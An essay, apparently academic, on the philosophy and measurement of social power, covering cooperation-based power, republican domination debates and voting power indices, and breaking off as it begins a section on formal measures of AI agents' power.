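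Another way to soften the demand is to require only that the agent has an action that succeeds with at least some probability *t*, rather than one that is guaranteed to succeed. The philosopher Romy Jaster's similar account of ability requires success in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which the agent intends to act. The condition about intention matters in cases like Mandelkern's example of a professor who, halfway through a lecture, is able to take off her shoes and leave the room but almost certainly won't. Her ability depends on her chance of succeeding if she tries, which is close to 1, rather than on her chance of doing it.

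We can combine the two changes by requiring an action that succeeds with probability at least *t* against everything in *B*. If Bell's vote is certain and Ahmed follows the chair's recommendation nine times in ten, the chair can get a youth club's grant approved with probability at least 0.9, no matter how Costa and Dunn vote. She has the power if we set *t* at 0.85 but not at 0.95.

A probability estimated from past behaviour is less secure, because people may change their behaviour when they notice what the agent is doing. Suppose there is no informant, and the smuggler has taken the coast road on 80% of nights. If the officer watched that road every night, the officer would catch him 80% of the time, as long as the smuggler kept to his habit. If the smuggler found out, he would switch to the hill road and the officer would never catch him. If the officer instead tossed a coin each evening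 to choose which road to watch, the officer would catch him only half the time, but the smuggler could not lower that figure, even if he knew about the coin.

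## Checking what the power rests on: other people's cooperation

Most social power depends on far more helpers than the customs officer's single informant, and those helpers can take it away by withdrawing their help. Menge points out that when a boss dismisses an employee, the HR department has to stop his pay, security has to keep him out of the building, the IT department has to close his account, and his colleagues have to stop working with him. If they all ignored the boss, the employee would still have his job. The philosopher Thomas Wartenberg uses the term *social alignment* for the pattern of other people's conduct that makes an agent's directions effective.

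Suppose the people who carry out a boss's dismissals do so because they like her and can't bear to see her sad. Her employees fear losing their jobs, so they work overtime when she tells them to, even if they would rather not. Unlike a boss whose staff stay late only when they feel generous, she can overcome resistance, and Menge accepts that she has a real ability to affect what they do. But she would lose that ability if she became less lovable, if HR stopped caring about her feelings, or if a law banned compulsory overtime. We also learn almost nothing about how other bosses get their way from knowing how she gets hers.

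This is a problem for anyone who wants power to explain a great deal. Bertrand Russell thought power was as fundamental to social science as energy is to physics. Menge argues that power could play that role only if it were what the philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls a *capacity*, a tendency that operates in many different settings. Aspirin, for example, has the capacity to relieve headaches. If something interferes, the headache may persist, but aspirin still makes its usual contribution, so what we learn from one patient helps us with the next.

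Researchers can seldom isolate social capacities by experiment, because controlling all the other factors would be impractical or unethical. Menge therefore looks for a theory that explains why some agents can reliably affect others in a wide range of cases. Such a theory can't assume that someone already has this kind of power. If we explain the boss's power over her staff by her power over HR, we still have to explain why HR obeys her.

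### Force, resources and acceptance

Most people respond to threats, but the boss's threat to dismiss people works only if she can dismiss them, which is the ability we wanted to explain. Physical force avoids this difficulty, because a robber with a loaded gun can make her victim hand over his wallet without anyone else's help. In Menge's example, she then forces him to sign over the deed to his house. The signature alone doesn't give her ownership or control of the house, which would require the cooperation of many other people, such as the officials who register property and the police who remove trespassers.

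Force also doesn't give anyone lasting superiority. In the state of nature that Hobbes describes, where people live without a government, one person may overpower another when circumstances favor her. But she can't stop others from overpowering her when circumstances change, because everyone is about equally strong and equally vulnerable. A sovereign can stay in control only because many people obey and support her commands.

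Dowding looks for power in people's resources instead. Menge objects that which resources work depends on what the agent is trying to do. He cites the political scientist David Baldwin, who observes that a state needs different resources to deter a nuclear attack than to influence another country's trade policy. We could specify the aim and the values and skills of everyone involved, but each added detail makes the account apply to fewer cases. Menge's more basic objection is that having a resource is itself a social ability. A newspaper owner can spread her views only while editors and printers work for her, and even a well is useful only to someone others allow to use it.

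The boss may have power because the people around her accept her directions. But if "accept" just means "comply with", we have only described their compliance. We need a reason why they would keep complying when conditions change, and Menge considers two.

Lukes suggests that people may comply because the powerful have led them to believe that the social order is natural, or that obedience is in their own interest. Menge agrees that this is a form of power, but such beliefs may fade unless someone keeps instilling them. In that case, the theory has to explain how the powerful can keep doing so, and for that it has to appeal again to status, resources or force.

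Hobbes offers a different reason. People may judge for themselves that accepting someone's authority is rational. An HR officer may think a dismissal unwise and still process it because the decision is the boss's to make. Menge imagines a firm owned by its employees, who have authorised the boss to assign their daily work. They have good reasons for this arrangement, and nobody has manipulated them. But some may find better jobs or stop caring about the firm's future. The arrangement also faces a collective action problem, because it benefits them only if nearly everyone takes part. Hobbes tried to show that obeying a sovereign is always rational, given the dangers of living without one, but Menge reports that many commentators think such problems defeat this argument too.

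### What theories of middling scope can do

Menge concludes that we have reason to doubt that there is a general theory of power. He doesn't claim to have ruled one out, because force, resources and acceptance might together achieve what none achieves alone. He leaves room for "mid-range" theories, which describe mechanisms that work reliably in a particular kind of society. One such theory might explain what force contributes in mostly peaceful democracies.

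A power may depend on social conditions and still be widespread. Aspirin relieves headaches only in bodies that absorb it, and a weightlifter loses her strength if she can't get food, but we still credit them with capacities because the conditions they need are so common. Similarly, many HR departments process dismissals because it is their job and they expect to lose it if they refuse, rather than out of personal loyalty. What we learn about one such firm is therefore evidence about others, as long as the law and working habits are similar.

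Menge could rightly reply that this is just a mid-range theory, which would tell us little about why pupils obey a teacher or why small states defer to large ones. His argument therefore still counts against Russell. But it doesn't prevent us from finding out how far a particular mechanism extends, and that is enough to tell whether this boss could dismiss people under a new owner or in another branch.

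Menge's complaint about circularity seems less convincing. Suppose that the HR officer obeys the boss because security would otherwise escort him out, and that the security guard obeys because HR would otherwise stop her pay. The boss's power over each depends on the other's compliance. Nothing else supports the arrangement, but it may be quite stable. This mutual dependence explains why neither of them leaves the arrangement, though not how it began. Menge's better point is that whether such an arrangement survives a shock depends on its details, such as whether the officer and the guard ever talk to each other.

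### One issue or many

Dahl and Lukes disagree about whether power over one issue is evidence of power over others. Their dispute goes back to the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who claimed in 1956 that a "power elite" made the decisions that shaped ordinary Americans' lives. Dahl objected that Mills hadn't specified which people, issues and decisions he meant, so nobody could test the claim. He added that a group with a lot of influence over one kind of issue need not have much over another, and that only investigation can show whether it does. Lukes wants attributions of power to "range across issues and contexts", so that a group's success on one issue gives some reason to expect success elsewhere.

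Menge describes this as a disagreement about what kind of disposition power is. Some dispositions show themselves in only one way, as solubility does when something dissolves. Others show themselves in many ways, as courage can in a battle, an illness or an argument with one's employer. Dahl treats power as like solubility, and Lukes treats it as more like courage.

Each view fits some cases. The committee chair can get funding for youth clubs but not for sports clubs, because Bell votes for youth clubs and against sports clubs. But a boss who can dismiss anyone can use the same threat to get overtime, silence about a safety problem or applause for a bad speech, provided that HR and security never ask what the dismissal is for. Whether the power to get one thing extends to others depends on what that power rests on. Watching the boss get overtime fifty times won't show whether she can also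 silence a whistleblower, but asking the HR officer whether he would process the whistleblower's dismissal might.

Dahl is therefore right that we have to investigate each new issue, but knowing why people help the group gives us somewhere to start. Lukes thinks that visible success on one issue can be evidence of hidden power on another. This inference is only as good as our evidence that the same people would support the group on both issues.

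### Keeping the cooperation going

Helpers can also change their minds over time. Wartenberg stresses that people have to keep renewing a social alignment, unlike a machine that just waits to be switched on. Somebody must pay the boss's employees every month, and the pay motivates them only while shops accept the money. That requires the continuing cooperation of many other people.

The boss could also lose power by using it. If she orders so much Saturday work that her staff lose heart and output falls, her own superiors may demote her, so she may keep her power by not asking for too much. If her staff have obeyed every order she has given, then, she may have a great deal of power, or she may have taken care to give only orders that they would put up with.

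In *Fictional Expectations and the Ontology of Power*, Menge (2020) thinks that Wartenberg doesn't explain why people experience power as solid if it depends on constant renegotiation. An employee who stops believing in the boss's power will still lose his job if he defies her. Searle has the opposite problem. His view that people collectively accept that certain positions carry rights and duties explains why they follow orders they dislike, but he assumes that this acceptance will survive conflict.

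Menge finds an answer in Hobbes. A sovereign can enforce her commands only if enough people support her, but people have little reason to support her unless she can already enforce them. They get out of this circle by acting as if she already had the power. Everyone who obeys her on that assumption helps to give her that power.

Money works in a similar way. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because he expects it to keep its value, and by accepting it he helps it keep that value. Menge calls such expectations *fictional* because people who act on them disregard the possibility that the cooperation will collapse. He doesn't mean that they are false, since they often come true because people act on them.

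The word still seems too strong. A clerk who obeys because she correctly expects her colleagues to obey isn't pretending anything. Menge allows that someone can worry about a financial crisis while spending money, as long as he acts as if its value were guaranteed. But a saver who has moved half his wealth into gold doesn't act as if money's value were guaranteed, and he still helps keep money in use when he buys bread. Menge only needs people to expect enough cooperation from others to make joining in worthwhile. That expectation explains why no single employee can end the boss's power, although all of them together could.

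An investigator should also look for how each person's cooperation depends on other people's. Suppose two prison governors each have five guards, all of whom obey orders. In one prison, each guard will keep obeying as long as at least two colleagues do, so any two guards can resign and the other three will carry on.

In the other prison, the guards need different amounts of reassurance:

| Guard | Obeys as long as |
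|---|---|
| Frost | Always obeys |
| Gill | At least one colleague obeys |
| Hart | At least two colleagues obey |
| Iqbal | At least three colleagues obey |
| Kerr | All four colleagues obey |

If Kerr resigns, the other four carry on. If Frost resigns, Kerr has only three obedient colleagues, so she stops obeying. Iqbal then has only two, so he stops, followed by Hart and finally Gill. The governor loses all her guards because the most loyal one left. On an ordinary day the two prisons look the same, so an investigator can distinguish them only by finding out what each guard would do if particular colleagues stopped obeying.

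### People who could combine but have not

In either prison, the guards could end the governor's power by agreeing to stop work together. If this alone gave them power over her, even when the idea had never occurred to them, the same would be true of every group that could get its way by combining. Since a few people acting together can overpower almost anyone, nearly everyone would then be under the power of countless groups.

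Philosophers have argued about this because of its consequences for the republican theory of freedom, whose best-known defender is Philip Pettit. On this theory, a person is free only if nobody has an uncontrolled power to interfere in her choices. Anyone with such a power *dominates* her. A slave with a kind master isn't free, even if the master never interferes, because the slave does as he likes only with the master's permission, and the master could lose his goodwill at any time. For the slave to be free, something outside the master's own will would have to control the master's power. In a good republic the law protects citizens from one another, and the people control the state by voting, protesting and, in the last resort, resisting it.

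Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that nobody can be free in this sense. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, though none could do it alone. If one master is ready to interfere and the other two refuse, the slave plainly depends on the goodwill of those two. If all three are benevolent, two of them would have to change their minds before he came to harm, but it would still make sense for him to flatter them, and only their own wills protect him.

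Simpson gives a more realistic version of the case. A Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchables", draws water from a village well that the upper castes also use. Within living memory, people lynched Dalits for this. Suppose the villagers have since rejected caste, and he draws water without thinking of danger. Republicans deny that a kind master's convictions make his slave free, so Simpson argues that they can't say the villagers' convictions make the Dalit free.

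A republican could answer that only single agents can dominate. Kolodny suggested a test that fits this answer. We imagine that one agent wants to interfere, hold everyone else's will fixed as far as possible, and ask whether the interference would happen. By this test, none of the three benevolent masters has power over the slave, because each would lack a partner. But no ordinary citizen has power over the state either, because nobody can carry out a revolution alone.

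Simpson thinks the test overlooks powers that people have only together. Holidaymakers who see a swimmer in trouble may be able to save him by forming a human chain, and it would be wrong to say they can't just because they haven't formed it yet. Simpson therefore adds a test in which we imagine that all the members of a group want to interfere by coordinating, while everyone outside the group stays as they are. By this added test, the people have power over the state, but the masters also have power over the slave, and the villagers over the Dalit.

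Republicans thus seem to face a dilemma. If merely possible coalitions have no power, the people can't control the state, which then dominates everyone. If such coalitions do have power, they themselves dominate everyone. Dowding had already raised a closely related objection in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*. Simpson concludes that freedom depends partly on civic virtue, so we can't avoid relying on other people's restraint.

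### Knowing that others would join in

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept that restraint alone doesn't remove domination, but deny that every possible coalition has power. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could attack her successfully, though none could do it alone. A hundred such people form 4,950 pairs, and by Simpson's test each pair has power over her.

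Lovett and Pettit disagree, even about a pair who would both like to attack her and would welcome a partner. Neither knows what the other wants, and they have no time or place to meet. They can't easily find out either, because in a healthy society anyone who asks around for a fellow attacker takes a considerable risk. Such a pair is only a *potential* team. A *capable* team is one whose members, if they both came to want the attack, would each know that the other wanted it and would know how to carry it out, or at least how to meet and plan it.

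A group can be capable without doing anything. Lovett and Pettit describe a Black customer who enters a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them tells him to leave, the others will help force him out. They dominate him even if they leave him alone. Citizens can be a capable team against their government in the same way, if they all know that anyone who protests against an abuse will get support. So the people may be able to control the state, even though random pairs of neighbours have no power over the jogger.

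This reply seems right about the jogger. She is protected from the two neighbours in much the same way that a locked safe is protected from someone who could open it by dialling a number they don't know. The reply works less well for Simpson's own cases. Three masters who see one another every day would probably soon find out if two of them turned against the slave. Lovett and Pettit accept that he may then have reason to fear them, but they say this is because the masters are likely to *become* able to interfere. But if two masters who came to share the wish to interfere would know it at once, they are already a capable team on Lovett and Pettit's definition, and the slave is under their power while all three are still benevolent. The same may be true of villagers who meet at the well every morning.

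Simpson's conclusion therefore seems to hold for some close-knit groups but not for strangers. Lovett and Pettit could accept this, since they agree that capable teams exist, and they want governments to make it harder for people to combine against others. Simpson himself calls it a triumph of governance when spontaneous group violence is unlikely.

Kolodny makes a similar objection to republicans in *The Pecking Order* (2023). He thinks it plausible that you would be encroached on if every other will, individual or corporate, willed it. If the mere possibility of this is enough for domination, and any kind of will can dominate, nobody can escape domination. He also answers the point about knowledge, arguing that the neighbours' ignorance is hardly an external constraint on them and that what they could do together is likely to become known.

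Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, replies that Kolodny conflates two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* an agent to interfere with you, so that whether you suffer interference depends on what that agent wants. Or it may be possible *that* an agent with this ability will come to exist. You are under someone's power only in the first case, and you are under it however unlikely the agent is to interfere. In the second case, you should worry in proportion to how likely such an agent is to appear.

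Pettit adds that people who don't know what they could do together don't yet have the power to do it. If they are likely to find out, domination is likely to begin, but it hasn't begun. This also answers Kolodny's point about external constraints. Pettit claims that the neighbours don't have such a power, so he doesn't have to treat their ignorance as a way of controlling it, which would be strange.

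Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, would rather give up the idea of domination than repair it. He thinks it is an unstable mixture of two concerns, one about protection from invasion and one about social hierarchy. The jogger has a good reason to want protection from her neighbours, but this doesn't make her their inferior. If he is right, republicans may be objecting to the wrong thing. Whether two neighbours have the power to attack her would still be a factual question, and Pettit's distinction helps us answer it.

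Pettit's distinction doesn't always give a stable answer, because people can move quickly from one side to the other. The holidaymakers may be strangers with no common plan until someone shouts, and a few seconds later they know they can form a chain. A claim about a group's power should therefore specify what its members could do if they combined, what they would have to learn first, how they could learn it, and what the first person to speak would risk. Suppose one of our prison governors puts her guards on separate shifts so that they never meet. If they all stopped work at once, she would be as helpless as before, but each guard would find it much harder to learn that the others were willing to stop.

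## Putting a number on power

Once we know whose help a power depends on, we may ask how large that power is, or whether one person has more of it than another. Voting researchers have made the most progress on these questions because a voting rule specifies exactly which combinations of people can carry a decision.

Suppose three partners run a firm. Lane has three votes, Moss has two and Nash has one, and a proposal needs four votes to pass. Moss has twice as many votes as Nash, but this gives him no more power. Either of them can pass a proposal with Lane, but they can't pass one without her because they have only three votes between them.

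The *Penrose-Banzhaf measure* of a person's power is the probability that their vote decides the result if everyone votes by tossing a fair coin. Lane's vote decides the result if at least one of the others votes yes, which happens in three of the four combinations of their votes, so she scores 0.75. Moss's vote decides it only if Lane votes yes and Nash votes no, so he scores 0.25. Nash scores 0.25 for the same reason.

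Lionel Penrose proposed the measure in 1946, and the American jurist John Banzhaf reinvented much of it in the 1960s. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, interpret it in terms of money. Suppose you will gain £1 million if a proposal passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and you know the voting rule but nothing about the partners' views. You should be willing to pay up to £750,000 for the use of Lane's votes, but only up to £250,000 for Moss's.

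Penrose started from a voter's success rate, meaning how often the voter is on the winning side. If everyone votes by tossing a coin, even someone whose vote never matters will be on the winning side half the time. He therefore doubled the success rate and subtracted one, which gives such a voter a score of zero. Felsenthal and Machover give the example of Luxembourg, which had one vote in the European Community's Council of Ministers from 1958 to 1972. No combination of the other members' votes ever left the decision to Luxembourg, yet it was on the winning side in 32 of the 64 possible divisions.

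*Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) points out that Penrose's shortcut works only if members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no. Evans's two fellow committee members each agree with her nine times in ten, independently of each other, so she is on the winning side in 99% of majority votes. Doubling that rate and subtracting one would give her a score of 0.98, but her vote decides the result only 18% of the time.

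The main rival to this measure is the *Shapley-Shubik index*, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954. To calculate it, we imagine the partners declaring their support one at a time, in random order, and find how often each of them brings the total to four. Lane does so in four of the six possible orders, and Moss and Nash in one each.

| Partner | Votes | Penrose-Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik |
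|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Moss | 2 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Nash | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Felsenthal and Machover warn that the queue is only a way of calculating the index. The index comes from the theory of bargaining, and it estimates what share of a fixed prize each voter can expect if the winning side divides the prize among its members. If the partners were voting on how to share a £60,000 bonus, Lane's expected share would be £40,000 and the others' £10,000 each. But most votes don't divide a prize. If the partners vote to move to a new office, the whole firm moves. The sociologist James Coleman made this objection in 1971, and it seems decisive for social power as we have defined it, because we want to know who can get the firm to move.

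The index can also be interpreted without a prize. Suppose each partner votes yes with probability *p*. Lane's vote then decides the result with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², and Moss's with probability *p*(1 − *p*). Setting *p* at 0.5 gives the Penrose-Banzhaf figures, and averaging over every value of *p* from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley-Shubik figures. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* shows that this relation holds generally. Moss scores lower on the average because it includes very popular and very unpopular proposals, on which his vote seldom decides the result. On this reading, both indices measure the probability that a partner's vote decides the result, and they differ only in the values of *p* they assume.

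### Why the classical indices leave preferences out

Suppose Nash always votes as Lane does. Moss's vote then never decides anything, but he still scores 0.25, because neither calculation uses information about what the partners want or how they get on.

Felsenthal and Machover defend this omission. They distinguish *a priori* voting power, which a voter has from the rule alone, from actual voting power, which also depends on diplomacy, how strongly people feel and how far apart their views are. In 1995 the four largest members of the European Union each had ten votes in the Council. The designers of the rule gave them equal votes without supposing that they would have equal influence. Felsenthal and Machover compare this to equality before the law, which doesn't make people equally successful either. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting Rule*,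 similarly says that the coin tosses represent a member's right to vote either way, not a prediction of how anyone will behave.

This is a good defence if we are writing the partnership agreement and don't know who the partners will be in twenty years. But if Moss wants to know whether he can stop next week's proposal, he would do better to ask about Nash.

### Whether an index of power may include preferences

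*The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (Braham and Holler 2005) argues that a power index must ignore players' preferences because power is a generic ability, which a player has whether or not she would ever want to use it. Her power lies in the strategies that the rules of the game give her, so an index that changes when her preferences change must be measuring something else.

This argument is appealing because a strong swimmer who hates the water can still swim a mile, and Lane keeps her veto even if she comes to like everything her partners propose.

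In *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (2004), Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén had taken a different approach, defining a player's power as how much the outcome would change if she behaved differently. In *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (2005), their reply to Braham and Holler, they note that the Penrose-Banzhaf index is formally the same as an index engineers use to measure how much a machine's reliability depends on each part. They think this should worry us because people, unlike machine parts, anticipate one another. The outcomes a player can choose between depend on what the other players will do, which depends on their preferences and sometimes on their beliefs about hers. Their example is Muammar Gaddafi, then the ruler of Libya. What he could buy with his oil money depended on what foreign governments thought he wanted to do with imported chemicals and engineering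 parts. When his intentions seemed to change, those governments revised their view of him, and he had more options.

Braham and Holler could answer that this concerns how Gaddafi came to have his options, and that his power still consists in the options themselves. Napel and Widgrén agree that power is about possible outcomes, not how much anyone enjoys them, and that once we have fixed a scenario, we can say what a player could do in it without mentioning preferences. The two pairs still disagree about which scenarios to count and how much weight to give each.

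Napel and Widgrén distinguish whether someone has power from how much they have. Plutonium and the xenon isotope that hospitals use in lung scans are both carcinogenic, but plutonium is far more dangerous, and asking only whether each causes cancer would hide that difference. They think a measure of power should give more weight to more likely scenarios and none to those that rational players would never bring about.

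They also argue that nobody can draw a clear line between what people can't do and what they won't do. Braham and Holler allow us to rule out an option if a phobia prevents someone from taking it. If a man always uses the stairs because he is claustrophobic, we may say that arriving by lift isn't an option for him, but we may not say this if he uses the stairs to lose weight. Yet a strong dislike of lifts can shade into a phobia. Napel and Widgrén quote David Hume, who thought himself as safe from an armed enemy who fears the magistrate as from one in chains.

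They seem right that we need weights, and that we can reasonably base them on other people's likely behaviour. To say that a manager can get Ahmed to resign, we have to exclude some of the things Ahmed is physically able to do. But their proposal to give no weight to what rational players would never do suits only some purposes. A landlord who could defeat any rent strike may never face one, because his tenants know they would lose. If strikes get no weight, the measure leaves out his capacity to defeat them, which the tenants would most want to know about before planning anything.

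Braham and Holler's worry does apply to some indices. Napel and Widgrén object that a 1999 index by Bernard Steunenberg and two colleagues treats a player's average satisfaction with the results as her power. Someone whose tastes happen to match the majority's could then score well by luck. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011), in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, defend the index, which takes account of preferences, decision rules and players' strategic reasoning. We can include all three without counting luck as power if we use preferences to predict what others will do and then measure how much difference the agent makes.

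### Giving credit for votes that did not decide the result

The indices described so far count a vote only if it was decisive. When Evans's committee votes unanimously, no single vote is decisive, so all three members score zero for a result they produced together. Abizadeh and Vetta designed their *recursive measure* to give members in this position partial credit.

The calculation starts from an actual division of votes. A voter scores 0 if she is on the losing side and 1 if her vote is decisive. If she is on the winning side but her vote isn't decisive, we take each member of that side who could switch without altering the result, work out the voter's score in the division that switch would produce, and average these scores. The measure is recursive because working out those scores may require us to repeat this step.

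Suppose Evans and both her colleagues vote yes. Any one of them can change sides and leave a majority of two. If either colleague changes sides, Evans is still in the majority and her vote is now decisive, so she scores 1. If Evans changes sides, she scores 0. Her score for the unanimous vote is the average of the three cases, 2/3.

If everyone votes by tossing a coin, a quarter of votes are unanimous, and Evans is in a majority of two in half of all votes. Her power is therefore 0.25 × 2/3 + 0.5 = 0.67, compared with 0.5 on the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. If her colleagues each agree with her nine times in ten, her power is 0.81 × 2/3 + 0.18 = 0.72. Her power on this measure therefore rises slightly when her colleagues come to agree with her, even though she is decisive less often.

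In the firm, Lane scores 0.83, and Moss and Nash score 0.35 each. All three scores are higher than on the Penrose-Banzhaf measure because the partners now get some credit for results that had votes to spare.

This helps to divide responsibility for a decision, but a briber still needs to know whose votes could change it. Beisbart's *Groups Can Make a Difference* (2008) comes closer to meeting that need, with a set of measures of the extent to which a voter can join groups of various sizes that could together change the result. If a briber learns that Evans can't change the result alone but could with one colleague, he knows how many people to approach.

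### Three agents and three reviewers

Weights matter even more when we measure somebody who influences voters from outside. Suppose that a request needs the approval of two out of three reviewers, and that each reviewer approves it independently with probability *p*. All three approve with probability *p*³, and exactly two approve with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The request therefore passes with probability

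*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If nobody intervenes, *p* is 0.7 in a friendly setting, 0.5 in a neutral one and 0.1 in a hostile one. The request then passes with probability 0.784, 0.500 or 0.028. Three agents would each like it to pass:

- Agent 1 changes nothing.
- Agent 2 raises *p* to 0.9, but only in the friendly setting.
- Agent 3 makes *p* equal to 0.7 in every setting.

Agent 2's help raises the probability that a request passes in the friendly setting from 0.784 to 0.972, a gain of 0.188. Agent 3's help adds nothing in that setting, because *p* was already 0.7, but in the hostile setting it raises the probability from 0.028 to 0.784.

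| | Passes without an agent | Agent 1 adds | Agent 2 adds | Agent 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly setting | 0.784 | 0 | 0.188 | 0 |
| Neutral setting | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.284 |
| Hostile setting | 0.028 | 0 | 0 | 0.756 |
| Average, equal weights | | 0 | 0.063 | 0.347 |
| Average, weights 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 | | 0 | 0.169 | 0.038 |

Testing the agents only in the friendly setting would make agent 3 look as powerless as agent 1. The friendly setting also limits how large an effect can be, because a request that already passes about 78% of the time can gain at most 21.6 percentage points.

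If we give the three settings equal weight, agent 3 has more than five times as much power as agent 2. But if 90% of requests go to friendly reviewers, 8% to neutral ones and 2% to hostile ones, and we weight the settings accordingly, agent 2 has more than four times as much power as agent 3. Both results use the same correct figures from the table, so the ranking depends on the weights.

The figures also depend on the reviewers deciding independently. If all three always made the same decision, the request would pass with probability *p*. Agent 2 would then add 0.2 in the friendly setting, and agent 3 would add 0.2 in the neutral setting and 0.6 in the hostile one. The rankings would stay the same here, but agent 3's equal-weight average would fall from 0.347 to 0.267. Before using the formula, an investigator should therefore find out whether the reviewers talk to each other.

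### Choosing the weights

Someone submitting a request next week without knowing which reviewers will get it should weight the settings by likelihood and ask agent 2 for help. The organisation that appointed the reviewers may be more concerned about agent 3. If reviewers are hostile mainly to requests that would do serious damage, the organisation relies on them to refuse those requests, and agent 3 can get most of them through.

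The organisation could allow for this by giving extra weight to settings where more is at stake. Suppose it keeps the same likelihoods but thinks an approval in the hostile setting matters ten times as much as one elsewhere. Multiplying the hostile setting's weight by ten gives agent 3 a total of 0.174 and agent 2 0.169, so agent 3 is now slightly ahead.

Equal weights are also a choice, because the averages they produce depend on how we list the settings. If we split the friendly setting into six kinds of friendly panel, and the agents had the same effects in each as before, there would be eight settings. The equal-weight averages would then be 0.141 for agent 2 and 0.130 for agent 3, even though the agents and reviewers hadn't changed.

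The weights depend on what we want the measure for, so Lukes and Haglund have a point when they say that measures of power are normatively loaded. The organisation should choose its weights before seeing the agents' effects, so that it can't pick weights that make a favoured agent look harmless.

An investigator who doesn't trust any set of weights could compare the agents' worst cases instead, but the result depends on what is measured. The smallest amount that each agent adds to the probability of approval in any setting is zero, so by that measure all three are equally powerless. The lowest probability of approval after each agent acts is 0.028 for agents 1 and 2, in the hostile setting, but 0.784 for agent 3. This is well short of the guarantee that strong effectivity requires, but agent 3's success doesn't depend on finding a friendly panel.

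We can calculate the worst case without estimating how likely each setting is, so it is useful when an opponent can choose the setting or when nobody knows what will happen. But a single setting can determine the result. Suppose we add a setting in which hostile reviewers meet in private, where no agent can reach them. Agent 3's lowest probability falls to 0.028, the same as everyone else's, even though it is as effective as before in the other three settings. We therefore have to decide which settings to include, and that choice can matter as much as the weights in an average.

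### The power to block

Everything so far concerns getting a request approved. Stopping a request takes a different capacity, and a single index can hide the difference. For example, Lane can stop any proposal in the firm by voting against it, but she can't pass one alone.

Coleman proposed separate measures of the formal power to initiate action and the power to prevent it. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), he analyses both in bodies such as the United Nations Security Council, which he found was originally almost unable to act. Leech explains that a member's power to *prevent* action is the share of successful votes that would have failed if she had withdrawn her support. Her power to *initiate* action is the share of failed votes that would have succeeded if she had supported them.

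In the firm, three of the eight possible divisions pass a proposal. All three need Lane's vote, so her power to prevent action is 1. Three of the five divisions that fail would pass if she switched her vote to yes, so her power to initiate action is 0.6. Moss scores one-third for preventing and one-fifth for initiating. Each partner's Penrose-Banzhaf figure is the harmonic mean of these two scores.

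If a simple majority decides and all the votes count, the power to prevent equals the power to initiate, so one figure is enough. Under other rules, the two can differ greatly. Leech mentions the International Monetary Fund, whose voting system lets the United States veto certain important decisions but not pass them alone. A fire alarm is the opposite case, because anyone in the building can set it off and hardly anyone can prevent others from doing so.

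Or suppose that a committee of ten can act only if it is unanimous. Each member's vote is decisive only if the other nine all vote yes. If everyone votes by tossing a coin, the probability of this is 1/512, or about 0.002, which is each member's power on the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. Yet each member can block anything the others want to do. Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) propose five conditions that a measure should satisfy when some voters have vetoes, and find that the Penrose-Banzhaf measure fails four of them.

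The same difficulty arises with the reviewers. Suppose a fourth agent completely controls one of the three and has no effect on the others. It then needs only one of the other two to approve a request it wants passed, or to refuse a request it wants to fail.

| | Passes without the agent | Agent makes its reviewer approve | Agent makes its reviewer refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly setting | 0.784 | 0.910 (up 0.126) | 0.490 (down 0.294) |
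| Neutral setting | 0.500 | 0.750 (up 0.250) | 0.250 (down 0.250) |
| Hostile setting | 0.028 | 0.190 (up 0.162) | 0.010 (down 0.018) |

Reviewers in the hostile setting refuse nearly everything, so the agent can hardly make a request less likely to pass. An investigator looking for the power to block requests should therefore focus on the friendly setting, even though it was the least informative place to test agent 3. The power to block requests and the power to get them approved also need separate tests. In the friendly setting, the agent is more than twice as good at stopping a request as at getting one approved, although its control over its reviewer is the same throughout.

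With equal weights, this agent adds 0.179 on average when it supports a request and takes away 0.187 when it opposes one. Someone who saw only these averages would think it was about equally good at both everywhere. Napel and Widgrén describe a similar case in sport. Two ice hockey players score the same number of goals over a season, but one is often tired on Saturdays after going out with friends the night before, and the other is often unfocused on Wednesdays after an afternoon with his children. The season totals are accurate, but a coach who used only them to choose Saturday's team would have no reason to prefer either player.

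It is therefore better to report the effect in each setting, and to give the weights behind any single figure. For example, we could report that agent 3 adds 0, 0.284 and 0.756 to the probability of approval in the friendly, neutral and hostile settings, which averages 0.347 with equal weights and 0.038 with the settings weighted by how often they occur. A reader who expects more hostile reviewers next year can then recalculate the average without repeating the tests. We should also report that nobody has tested whether agent 3 can stop a request.

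## What the formal measures of AI power count and miss

A voting rule specifies which people can carry a decision. Most formal work on the power of AI agents instead starts from a model of an environment, which specifies what happens after each action the agent might take. If the agent acts through other people, the model has to include their responses, so any measure of the agent's power depends on how the modeller assumed those people would respond.

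Suppose an agent could be in one of two states. In state A, the agent can enter any of three rooms if a clerk cooperates, but only the unlocked front room if he refuses. In state B, there is no clerk, and the agent has keys to two other rooms. We don't know what the agent will want, so we draw each room's value independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and assume that the agent enters the best room it can. The expected value of the best of *n* rooms is *n*/(*n* + 1), so state A is worth 3/4 if the clerk cooperates and 1/2 if he refuses, while state B is worth 2/3.

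If the clerk helps with probability *q*, state A is worth

3*q*/4 + (1 − *q*)/2 = 1/2 + *q*/4,

which is more than 2/3 only if *q* is above 2/3. So the keys are better if he refuses more than one request in three.

### POWER

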